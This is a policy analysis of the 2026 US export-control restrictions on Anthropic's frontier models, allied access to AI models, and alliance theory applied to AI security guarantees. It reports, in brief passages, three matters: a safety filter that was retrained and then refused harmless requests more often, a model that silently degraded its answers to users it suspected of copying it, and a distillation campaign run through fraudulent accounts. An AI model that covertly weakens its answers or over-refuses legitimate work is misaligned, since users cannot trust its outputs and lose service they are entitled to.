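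Even if the models are controllable technology, Commerce would still have to show that using them counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a person who types a request and reads the answer never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

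Commerce would probably reply that users can train an imitation on a model's answers (distillation), so giving access is close to giving away the technology. The Harvard essay counters that a skilled engineer can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different argument, that a single answer could be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled item. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

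On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. Allies have less at stake in such a case than American customers do. The best arguments in the Harvard essay concern foreigners inside the United States. Even if they succeeded, a ministry in Oslo would still have to deal with the separate rule on sending items abroad. A developer that has lost one dispute with the government may also comply with an informal request that no court can review.

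### The partial licence and the lifting

Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to one source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). One of the offices was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also comes up in the September episode. OpenAI limited the release, so allied customers could have lost early use of an American model that month without any letter from Commerce.

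On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed himself, writing to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that more than 100 American institutions could now receive it, including large companies and government agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. A German engineer at a listed American firm could therefore use Mythos 5, but Anthropic still needed a licence to provide it to the German government's cyber defenders. Commerce had evidently concluded that it could manage the risk by vetting organisations, and it started with American ones.

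Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated on 30 June that the company was still coordinating with the government to expand Mythos 5 access to Glasswing partners at home and abroad, although a licence was no longer required. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models was restored, but it did not list the foreign organisations that had regained access to Mythos 5.

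In return for the lifting of the restrictions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the US government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also retrained the software that blocks dangerous requests, which caused it to refuse harmless ones more often. The company's own list of promises also includes early access for the government's testers, computing power reserved for their research, and advance copies of its threat reports. The promises do not mention AISI, which had helped test Fable 5 before launch.

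In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick said his office had worked closely with Anthropic to approve the model and to strengthen American leadership in AI. In his letter, however, Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" and to require a licence again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

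Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. The prospect of such limits puts pressure on companies to take part in the voluntary framework. In August CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of organisations that receive their most capable cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported the White House's reply that participation was voluntary. If CNBC's sources are right, an allied agency that wants such a model needs approval from the US government as well as the company.

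### How allies and experts responded in June

By 15 June a group of cybersecurity specialists had written an open letter urging the government to reverse its decision. Spencer Fane counts more than 80 security executives among the signatories, while Baran refers to more than 100 researchers who objected publicly. The specialists argued that officials had overstated the threat and that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Their expertise gives their view of the threat some weight, though many of them also had a professional interest in using the models.

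The G7 summit in Evian, France, took place within days of the letter, giving the other six members, all of which have defence treaties with the United States, an early chance to raise the matter with Trump in person. European leaders met there with Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and other AI companies. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive, and the meeting produced little beyond the companies' remarks on collaboration and regulation. Afterwards Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and news emerged that the White House and the company were working on a way to grade the severity of flaws in AI models. RUSI's analysis treats the Europeans as trying to join a conversation between Washington and one company.

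The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, and RUSI expected the shutdown to strengthen the case for European alternatives. But the Commission still signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June, while the controls were in place, so it evidently did not consider the shutdown reason enough to stay out. NATO's leaders did not meet in Ankara until 7 July, a week after Commerce lifted the controls.

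Some of the sharpest official criticism came from Washington. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His answer has some merit, since a public rule can take months and a dangerous flaw may need attention the same day. But the need for speed does not explain why Commerce gave allied governments no way to request an exemption for their own defenders.

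### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

During the summer, AISI's voluntary agreements with developers still seemed to work. On 28 September, The Next Web reported what AISI had found when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun releasing the model at the start of September.

By then AISI already lacked access to Anthropic's newest model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. In a letter published in September, AISI confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as Anthropic had made clear. The reason for withholding it is not on record, and Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report described in NDTV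 Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment, and neither the request nor the names of the officials who made it have been published. The order of events is unclear, although several outlets, including LBC in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, present the request as the cause of Anthropic's refusal. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted that refusal as Anthropic's second in a month, so the company may have been withholding models before the request that Politico described, or officials may have asked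 more than once.

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared a new model with partners, and the developers are American companies. The first reason is sensible, because a government's first duty is to its own networks. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every additional organisation with early access could leak those flaws or lose control of its access. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which follows the Telegraph's account, adds a more political motive: Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. That description does not fit AISI well, because AISI is an agency of an allied government.

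The British, however, had a practical complaint. AISI's tests are most useful before a model reaches customers, while the developer can still change it. Under the June executive order, the American review can last up to 30 days. If a developer released its model as soon as the review ended, AISI would have little or no time to report a problem the Americans had missed, and Britain would be relying on the American assessment.

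The two governments' supporters also disagree about whether the request was new. The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", while most of the press described a decision Washington made in September. Some evidence supports the official. The June order already gave the US government first access, Mythos 5 returned to American institutions before foreign ones, and GPT-5.6 went first to partners the government had approved. But AISI had tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. Both accounts could be accurate if American priority was already the policy and the explicit request to keep models from AISI was a new, stricter way of enforcing it.

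### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, so the evidence for Washington's side of the reversal was the Telegraph's account.

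The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that Britain had been working with Washington to "retain" pre-release access for AISI, a word that avoided admitting a loss. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the change, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

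Narayan named only one of the models that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Politico's story was about Anthropic and OpenAI, so this example does not show that AISI had regained access to either company's new models. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation, and he probably would not have said so publicly without American assurances. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

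Reporters also asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither government appears to have published any terms, and as of early December 2026 his remarks seem to be the latest official account of AISI's access.

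## What states gain by securing and sharing AI with allies

The US government lifted both of its 2026 restrictions within weeks, and it has practical reasons to want allies to use good AI and guard it well. A model stolen in one country can do harm in any other, and American bases abroad depend on allies' power and water. Export controls fail unless the countries that make chips and chipmaking tools apply them too. Foreign customers bring revenue and influence, and a government that controls access can ask for something in return. Governments may also share AI to reassure other partners, but these five motives would exist even if no other partner knew about the sharing.

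### Public goods and club goods

The economics of alliances helps explain why states share some of these benefits freely and ration others. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why NATO's large members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than its small ones. Their answer starts from collective goods. A good is collective if non-payers cannot feasibly be excluded from it, if supplying one more user costs little or nothing, or both. Deterrence meets both conditions. They noted that once NATO was defending Germany and France, also defending Belgium cost almost nothing extra.

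After a defender reports a software flaw and the software's maker issues a fix, every user can install it, including users in rival states and in countries that paid nothing. One user's installing the fix also leaves no less of it for others. Economists call a good with both properties a public good. Hosted access to a model is different because the developer, or a government with authority over it, can refuse a user. Serving one more ministry costs fairly little, at least while chips are plentiful. Economists call a good that members can share but outsiders cannot use a club good.

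Suppose testing a new model for dangerous abilities costs $8 million, and the findings are worth $6 million to the United States, $3 million to Britain and $2 million to Japan. The test is worth $11 million to all three together, but no government would pay for it alone. If the price fell to $5 million, the United States would pay for the whole test and the other two would have no reason to contribute. In general, each ally spends until the cost of one more unit equals its own benefit from that unit, but the alliance would do best to spend until the cost equals the members' combined benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore predict that an alliance will produce too little of a public good and that its largest member will pay more than its share.

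Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction that members with larger economies spend a larger share of them on defence, using the 14 NATO members with armed forces in 1964. The rank correlation between economic size and defence share was 0.49, significant at the 5% level. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product and Luxembourg 1.7%. This is modest evidence, since it covers one year and the American budget also paid for commitments outside NATO. Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola, had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser use that war to illustrate how purely national benefits lead a country to keep larger forces than the alliance alone would justify.

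If the theory carries over to AI, allies will do too little testing and patching and will leave most of it to the United States. National benefits should reduce the problem here too. An ally that distrusts American test results and pays for its own testers adds to what the whole alliance knows. Companies have a similar incentive to do too little. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber strategist now at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects developers planning to go public to find it harder to justify funding free access for defenders. Ferren wants the US government to make up the difference.

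A developer can charge for access and turn away anyone who does not pay, so access itself does not suffer from this kind of shortage. An ally's access depends instead on whether the developer and the US government want to provide it.

### Theft and the number of holders

Model weights are worth stealing because they save the thief the cost of training. A RAND study of how to protect weights (2024) cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, whereas using it to write about 750 words costs less than half a cent. A thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models belonged to Meta and Mistral, and both developers had given copies to outsiders before the leaks.

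Someone who steals model weights from a data centre in the Netherlands can use them to attack a hospital in Ohio. The United States therefore has a reason to improve security wherever an ally holds a copy, even if it does not care about the ally's own losses.

The risk of theft grows with the number of holders. Suppose that each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing the weights in any year. The chance that all *n* holders keep them safe that year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The 2% and 10% figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates of any holder's security.

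| Who holds the weights | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One holder at 2% | 2.0% |
| Five holders at 2% each | 9.6% |
| Ten holders at 2% each | 18.3% |
| One holder at 2% and one at 10% | 11.8% |

When one holder's security is much weaker than the other's, most of the risk of theft comes from the weaker one. Suppose the weaker holder has a 10% chance of having its copy stolen and the stronger holder has a 2% chance. Helping the weaker holder reduce its chance to 2% would lower the chance that at least one copy is stolen from 11.8% to 4.0%. If the stronger holder instead spent the money on making its own copy impossible to steal, the total would still be 10%.

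The assumption of independence is doubtful. If every holder runs the same security software, one flaw could expose them all. Thefts would then come in clusters, and the chance of at least one theft would be lower than the table shows. But an intelligence service can look for the weakest holder and concentrate on it, which would raise that holder's risk.

One objection to sharing is that, in this calculation, the developer can keep the risk at 2% by giving nobody else the weights, which also costs less than guarding ten sites. Fear of theft is therefore a poor reason to share more with allies, though it is a good reason to protect what they already hold, including chips and know-how.

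Hosted access largely avoids the problem. Ten governments can use a model while one company holds the weights, so the risk of theft in the example stays at 2% instead of rising to 18.3%. RAND points out that most uses do not require reading the full weights, so developers can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. OpenAI described such a policy in October 2023, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It shared the weights of its most capable models only with Microsoft, and everyone else used the models over a network. Even then, both OpenAI and Microsoft held the weights. A developer that runs its model in an ally's own data centre, perhaps to keep the ally's data in the country, adds another holder.

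Users can still copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's own findings, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter and publicly supports export controls. If the findings are right, refusing access to an allied ministry would have done little to stop the copying, since the accounts were fraudulent, though intruders can also take over a ministry's account.

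Measures against copying can also harm honest users. According to Ferren, Anthropic apologised on 11 June 2026 after it emerged that Claude Fable 5 had been silently limiting its responses to users suspected of trying to replicate it. An allied agency that unknowingly receives worse answers might draw the wrong conclusion about its own networks.

Methods for building better models are harder to contain than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways these methods could leak, and some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Ordinary users of a hosted model rarely learn these methods, so staff exchanges and joint testing carry more of this risk than hosted access does, even though they look like the safer forms of cooperation.

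### Allied networks and American bases

American forces abroad depend on civilian systems that they do not control. Ferren's example is Japan, where US military installations rely on local power, water and communications. An attacker could delay those forces by shutting down the power company instead of attacking the bases. If the company first used a capable AI model to find and fix its security flaws, the bases would be safer too. The United States would benefit from this whether or not Japan trusted its promises.

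The best objection is that Japan can receive patches without having access to the model. An American company can use the model to find a flaw in a widely sold program, and the Japanese utility receives the fix along with everyone else. This works well for common office software but less well for a power station, where engineers have to find out which old or custom equipment they are running and whether a change would interrupt supply. Ferren says industrial control systems of this kind receive too little attention, and he wants the US government to help test them.

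He also accepts that some attackers will get the same tools. He thinks defenders still gain on balance, as they do from open-source software and from bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. The comparison is reasonable, but he offers no measurements for frontier models.

Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind the best American ones, so a utility that gains access a year late may already face attackers with equivalent tools. The argument best supports early access for a limited group of operators. It gives Washington much more reason to help a water company beside an American base than a retailer in a country where the United States has no forces.

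### Export controls and the countries that supply them

The United States can forbid Nvidia to sell a chip to China, but other countries make much of the equipment and many of the parts needed to produce it. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, concludes that the success of American controls therefore depends on allies' ability to apply their own. If one supplier kept selling a machine that the others withheld, China would still get the machine, and the others would lose the sale without preventing that.

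Allies can generally control exports of some advanced chips and equipment, although CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* found that they often lack equivalents of two American tools: the Entity List of restricted foreign organisations, and the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. When an ally does not follow Washington's lead, the reason may therefore be weak enforcement or reluctance. Washington could reduce that reluctance by offering access to American AI in return for cooperation.

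According to RAND's paper on Japan, such an exchange might give the United States the help of a country that controls key inputs, has advanced AI of its own, and can let foreign AI into its market or keep it out. Japan also helps shape global standards and has its own ties to other countries that matter to the supply chain. Washington cannot order Japan to use these strengths in America's favour. Harold makes a similar case for South Korea, and adds closer military cooperation on AI as a possible benefit.

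However, the United States has often obtained cooperation on controls without offering access. According to CERRE, it pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting high-end lithography machines to China despite ASML's opposition. The European Commission and several European governments joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while Washington was withholding two of Anthropic's models from them. Offering access therefore seems useful for securing cooperation, but not necessary.

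Pressure may work less well over time. Controls need customs officers and prosecutors to enforce them year after year, and a government that resents a policy can enforce it slowly without renouncing it. CERRE lists European positions on China and the unpredictability of American policy among the barriers to closer cooperation on AI. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes a fierce debate, often conducted without real-world data, about how the controls affect equipment makers. An ally that believes its industry is losing money will probably want something in return, even if it can't prove the loss.

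### Selling American models abroad

A ministry that builds its software around one country's models will find it expensive to switch, because its staff learn those tools and its suppliers adapt to them. Its payments also help fund the next generation of models. The US government wants American companies to get that business before Chinese ones do. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes the American AI Export Program, which Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, detailed at India's AI summit in 2026. The programme offers new financing, technical help from a corps within the Peace Corps, and an initiative to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. NYU DRI's *Building Trusted AI Ecosystems* describes the programme as the commercial half of a strategy and Pax Silica as the diplomatic half.

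Developers make the same argument. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) announced that Meta would let France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions use its Llama models for national security. Meta had already given the United States' Five Eyes partners permission in late 2024. Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called wide adoption of open models essential to American and allied leadership in AI. He was promoting his company's product, but the offer has lasting value for allies because a government can adapt Llama with its own secret data and Meta cannot switch off the copy.

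The commercial motive does not favour allies in particular, because a paying customer in India or the United Arab Emirates brings in as much revenue as one in Norway. It also does not require the United States to share its most capable models, since companies can sell good general-purpose models widely and reserve the best cyber tools for Americans. Commercial interest therefore explains the export programme well but gives little reason for an allied cyber agency to have Claude Mythos 5.

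Restrictions can also deter the customers that the programme is meant to attract. In late June a State Department representative responded to this concern in The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". The two are compatible, since every exporter protects some secrets, but buyers also care about interruptions. Ferren argues that allies will not adopt models that a developer can silently weaken or that Washington restricts without warning. He adds that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told G7 leaders that the June ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

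The value of European adoption to the United States also depends on how AI develops. Giambertoni's study for RAND sets out four scenarios that differ in where AI creates the most value and how open advanced models become. Work on testing standards and lithography is useful in all four, but she recommends adjusting three other forms of cooperation according to the gap in test scores between closed and open models and the difference in profit margins between general-purpose and specialised providers. If open models caught up, for example, European buyers would have less need for access to American AI, and Washington would gain less by granting it.

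Giambertoni calls European wariness a legitimate response to "accumulated asymmetry" rather than hostility. She warns that American private investment in European AI infrastructure could prevent the broader access that the alliance should secure. Investors put data centres where they earn the most, which may not be where allied defenders need them.

### Different partners for different purposes

Protecting bases, enforcing export controls and selling software call for different partners. In the Hoover Institution essay *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) propose three progressively wider circles of cooperation. They worry most about strategic surprise, the possibility that an enemy will do something with AI that nobody had prepared for.

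Members of the smallest circle would train and test models specifically for their capacity to cause harm, to learn what an enemy could do and develop countermeasures. Zelikow and colleagues would start from the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes. They would not automatically admit the rest of the Five Eyes, because that group grew out of wartime signals intelligence and a partnership on AI needs members who are "ready, willing, and able". Keeping the circle small also limits the number of places from which a thief could steal the results.

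A larger circle would bring together the countries that supply AI hardware. Outside China, the essay names the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. In one version of a suppliers' group, the leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe AI with members that accepted safeguards on their own AI activities. Hardware controls might enforce the agreement. Zelikow and colleagues think this idea is worth exploring but do not endorse it, because governments have not yet settled their relations with the companies. The circle would also include a wider community of safety institutes, in which China could take part.

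The widest circle would share scientific findings with almost everyone, as the international scientific report on AI safety already does with a panel of 30 countries, including China. This arrangement fits the economics fairly well because findings about common dangers are useful to everyone and lose little value as they spread, unlike methods for building a dangerous model, which are valuable partly because few people have them.

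The plan is politically difficult, however, because Japan and the Netherlands, which Washington needs most for export controls, would be suppliers in the larger circle but might not receive the smallest circle's sensitive work. They could reasonably ask why they get less for their contribution than Britain does. Britain's place also proved less secure than the essay assumed in December 2024, since the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from Britain's institute.

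### Access as leverage

Sharing frontier models can also give Washington influence over allies on other issues. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes frontier models, chips and infrastructure as new tools of American influence, part of a broader approach that treats alliances as transactions. The argument holds only if allies value the models and lack a good substitute, and if Washington can withdraw access without much harm to itself.

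Defence treaties rarely offer this kind of leverage. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that once a large power signs one, it loses its strongest bargaining tool, the threat not to help. That threat is hard to believe in any case, because abandoning a small ally to a common enemy makes the enemy stronger. Hosted access gives the large power a more usable threat. The United States can cut off an allied ministry's access to a model for a fortnight and then restore it, without any loss of territory. When the Commerce Department lifted the June controls on Anthropic's models, it kept the power to restrict them again.

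There is little sign so far that this leverage has won large concessions. On 1 July, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. According to Axios, he also said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". OpenAI's model gave the EU an alternative to Anthropic, but the US government has authority over both companies.

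Using the leverage also encourages allies to look for ways around it. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from that choice, but the idea extends beyond its customers. According to Akabane, Japan's policy of strategic autonomy aims to manage dependence so that nobody can exploit it, rather than to achieve complete self-sufficiency.

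Unlike the other motives, leverage also gives a government a reason to keep an ally's access revocable. A water company beside an American base is most useful to Washington if its access never lapses, and a customer is more likely to buy a service it can rely on. But a government that wants leverage must be able to withdraw access, and a firm promise would give up much of that freedom. A government that shares mainly for influence will therefore probably prefer short terms and vague commitments.

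## What an AI security guarantee is, and the fears of abandonment and entrapment

An AI security guarantee is a promise by one state, the guarantor, to protect another state with frontier AI or give it continued access to that AI, including in a crisis. The crisis condition matters most because an ally wants a commitment firm enough to plan around. If a government shares a model in peacetime but remains free to stop when a conflict begins, the access is useful, but its ally would be unwise to build its defences on the model.

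Several similar arrangements fall outside this definition. A contract between a ministry and a developer is not a guarantee, because no state has promised anything. A sale of chips is not one either, because a government can approve sales one year and refuse them the next. Meta's offer of its Llama models doesn't count because it comes from a company, though a downloaded copy is in one way safer than a guarantee. None of the six main allied agreements since 2024, including Pax Silica, contains such a guarantee.

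### Three versions of the promise

A guarantor could promise to defend an ally with AI. If intruders got into Norway's power grid, for example, American analysts would run a frontier model to find them, work out how they got in and write fixes. Norway would receive the protection without using the model itself.

Alternatively, the guarantor could promise the ally continued access to the model. Norwegian engineers would then use it themselves, both before and during an attack.

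The weakest version is a promise to consult before cutting off access. The United States could still restrict the model, but it would have to talk to Norway first, which would give Norway time to object, ask for an exemption or move its work to another model. This is barely a guarantee, since the United States could consult and then do what it had already planned, but the delay would still give Norway modest protection.

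Older alliances offer two models, ordinary defence pacts and nuclear umbrellas. Rapp-Hooper (2015) compares them in *Absolute Alliances* and calls the umbrellas nuclear security guarantees. These are formal treaties in which a nuclear power promises to aid another state if that state is attacked. She counts 54 such guarantees since 1945, of which the United States gave 35, the Soviet Union and later Russia 14, and Britain five.

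Members of an ordinary pact pool their forces, often against a particular danger. Rapp-Hooper's data include 234 ordinary pacts, which last about 20 years on average. Of these, 95 specify the threat in some form. Nuclear guarantees last about twice as long and rarely name an enemy. At the highest level of escalation, they also depend on weapons that only one side of the pact has.

Like a nuclear guarantee, a promise to defend an ally with AI would require the ally to trust someone else to act with a tool it did not hold. But a nuclear guarantee relies partly on the threat of terrible punishment and works best if nobody ever tests it. A state defending an ally with AI would have to actually keep intruders out, perhaps every week, because few cyberattacks are serious enough to justify a threat of war.

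Such a promise might also add little to the treaties that allies already have. Guarantors do not usually declare what means they will use, so if a cyberattack triggered NATO's mutual defence clause, the United States could already defend Norway with AI, but would not have to. Rapp-Hooper finds that no nuclear guarantee automatically commits the guarantor to use force. When senators asked in 1949 whether NATO's clause could lead to an automatic declaration of war, Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, answered, "Unequivocally, 'no'."

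Rapp-Hooper argues that guarantors have good reasons to be vague. An enemy that knew exactly which attacks would bring in the guarantor could safely carry out all the others. A treaty meant to last for decades also has to cover dangers nobody has foreseen, and a guarantor that was never precise has less to lose by staying out. The first reason largely disappears for a promise of access to AI, because vagueness leaves the ally guessing, and the ally needs to know whether its tools will run next month. Rapp-Hooper quotes Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, who thought American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Soviets but 95% to reassure the Europeans. A promise of access only has to reassure the ally, which by Healey's estimate is the harder task.

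The promise to consult also has precedents, such as Britain's 1957 treaty with Malaya. The two governments agreed to consult if someone threatened an attack, and if an attack came, each would take the action it considered necessary. A pact that promises only consultation is a defence pact by Rapp-Hooper's standard, but not a security guarantee.

| Promise | What the guarantor owes | When it has to deliver | Who holds the means |
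|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defence pact | Military help, often against a specified threat | In war | Both allies |
| Nuclear umbrella | Defence of the ally's territory, by means it need not name | In war, and ideally never | The guarantor's government |
| To defend with AI | Use of frontier AI to protect the ally | During each attack | The guarantor's government and a developer |
| To keep up access | Uninterrupted use of a model | Every day | A developer |
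| To consult first | Talks before it cuts access | Before each restriction | The guarantor's government |

### How access differs from military protection

An ally with hosted access finds out every day whether the service works, whereas it will probably never see a nuclear umbrella in use. But two years of good service in peacetime are a poor guide to what Washington would do during a war over Taiwan, when American agencies might want all the available computing power for themselves.

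Hosted access to an AI model can end within hours, as it did in June 2026, or get worse without any announcement, whereas a withdrawal of US troops from Germany would take months and the Germans would see it happening. An ally can check for hidden limits by giving the model the same set of problems every week and comparing the scores. But this check covers only the kinds of problem in the set, and the ally may need something quite different in an emergency.

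The president commands US nuclear weapons, but private companies own the frontier AI models. The US government can forbid a company to serve an ally much more easily than it can supply the ally itself. Rapp-Hooper distinguishes two kinds of promise that nuclear powers make. A positive guarantee is a promise to come to a state's aid, while a negative assurance is a promise of restraint, such as not using nuclear weapons against states that have none. An American promise of AI access would probably be mostly negative, because the government can most easily promise not to stop companies from serving an ally.

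A frontier model can also lose its lead within a year, whereas a nuclear warhead can remain a deterrent for decades. If a guarantor promised access to a specific model, it could keep its promise while the ally fell steadily behind its attackers. A useful promise would need a standard that rises as models improve, such as access to the best model that the guarantor's own civilian agencies use for the same work.

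### Three hard cases

**A model withdrawn from everyone.** If a developer finds a dangerous fault and switches its model off worldwide, the guarantor has broken a promise of uninterrupted access, but not a promise to treat the ally as well as its own citizens. Equal treatment is the more realistic promise, since no government would want to bind itself to keep a dangerous model running. A guarantee can allow for such exceptions. Moral philosophers face a similar problem in deciding when a state may break its duty to defend an ally. In *High, Dry and Allied*, Rubin rejects two extreme views and argues for a moderate one.

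The June 2026 shutdown is harder to judge, because the government's order singled out foreigners but everyone lost access. A promise of equal treatment has to apply to what the guarantor orders. Otherwise, a discriminatory order would be acceptable whenever a company found it too difficult to apply selectively. By that standard, Washington would have broken such a promise if it had made one. It would also have broken a promise to consult, unless it had talked to allied governments before sending the letter.

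**A model delayed by three weeks.** In September 2026 the White House wanted American agencies to examine new models before Britain's testers did. Whether a delay like this breaks a promise depends on what the ally needs the model for. If a model stays the best available for six months, a water company that gets it three weeks late loses about 12% of that time and can use the previous model in the meantime. But a tester may lose its only chance to examine the model before release, and a defender facing an attack needs the model that same week. If a guarantee did not state a maximum delay, all three users would be left arguing about whether the promise had been broken.

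Suppose Washington asks a developer to serve an allied ministry and the developer declines, perhaps because it is short of chips or objects to military work. If Washington promised only not to interfere, which lawyers call a duty of conduct, it has kept its word, but the ally still has no model. If it promised that the ally would be able to use one, which lawyers call a duty of result, it has failed even though it tried. An ally would prefer a duty of result, but a government that does not own the models will be reluctant to accept one.

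An ally that is refused access to a model may not know whether the developer or the guarantor made the decision. Britain's testers could not tell whether Anthropic or the US government had decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 from them. For its promise to mean something, a guarantor would at least have to tell the ally when a refusal was its own decision.

### Snyder's alliance security dilemma

Even a well-drafted promise would leave both sides uneasy about abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment is an ally's failure to deliver what it promised when it is needed. Entrapment occurs when an ally draws a state into a conflict or policy it does not want. The political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, credits both concepts to a 1981 book by Michael Mandelbaum. Snyder himself showed how reducing one danger tends to increase the other.

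Snyder's model has two stages. In the first, states decide whether to form alliances. He assumes that no state is aggressive, that none can be sure of the others' intentions, and that there is no time to find allies once a war has begun. Each state therefore seeks allies for fear of being alone, and they end up in rival blocs that leave nobody much safer. In the second stage, the alliances exist and each member decides how firmly to support its partners.

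If Britain worries that the United States will cut off its access to frontier models, it can draw closer by adopting American export controls, buying American systems and defending American policy in other capitals. The United States then gets more from the relationship and has more to lose by ending it, so it is less likely to abandon Britain. But Britain has taken on policies it might not have chosen and neglected its alternatives. A partner that is sure of British support can also be more demanding. Snyder observes that an ally may become more intransigent when it has support, and that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. If Britain kept its distance, it would be freer to refuse American demands, but the United States would have less to lose by abandoning it.

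A made-up example shows why Norway might choose a close relationship and the Netherlands a loose one. Suppose that each year, an ally in a loose relationship has a 30% chance of losing access and a 10% chance of having to adopt a damaging export control. In a close relationship, the chances are 10% and 40%. Losing access would do either ally 10 units of harm. The export control would do 4 units of harm to Norway but 10 to the Netherlands, because of ASML.

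Norway's expected loss is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4 if it keeps its distance and 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 if it draws closer, so it should draw closer. The Netherlands' expected loss is 4.0 if it keeps its distance and 5.0 if it doesn't, so it should keep its distance. The example treats the damage from abandonment as fixed, which is a large simplification for AI because an ally that draws closer usually builds more of its work around the guarantor's models. Drawing closer therefore makes abandonment less likely but more damaging.

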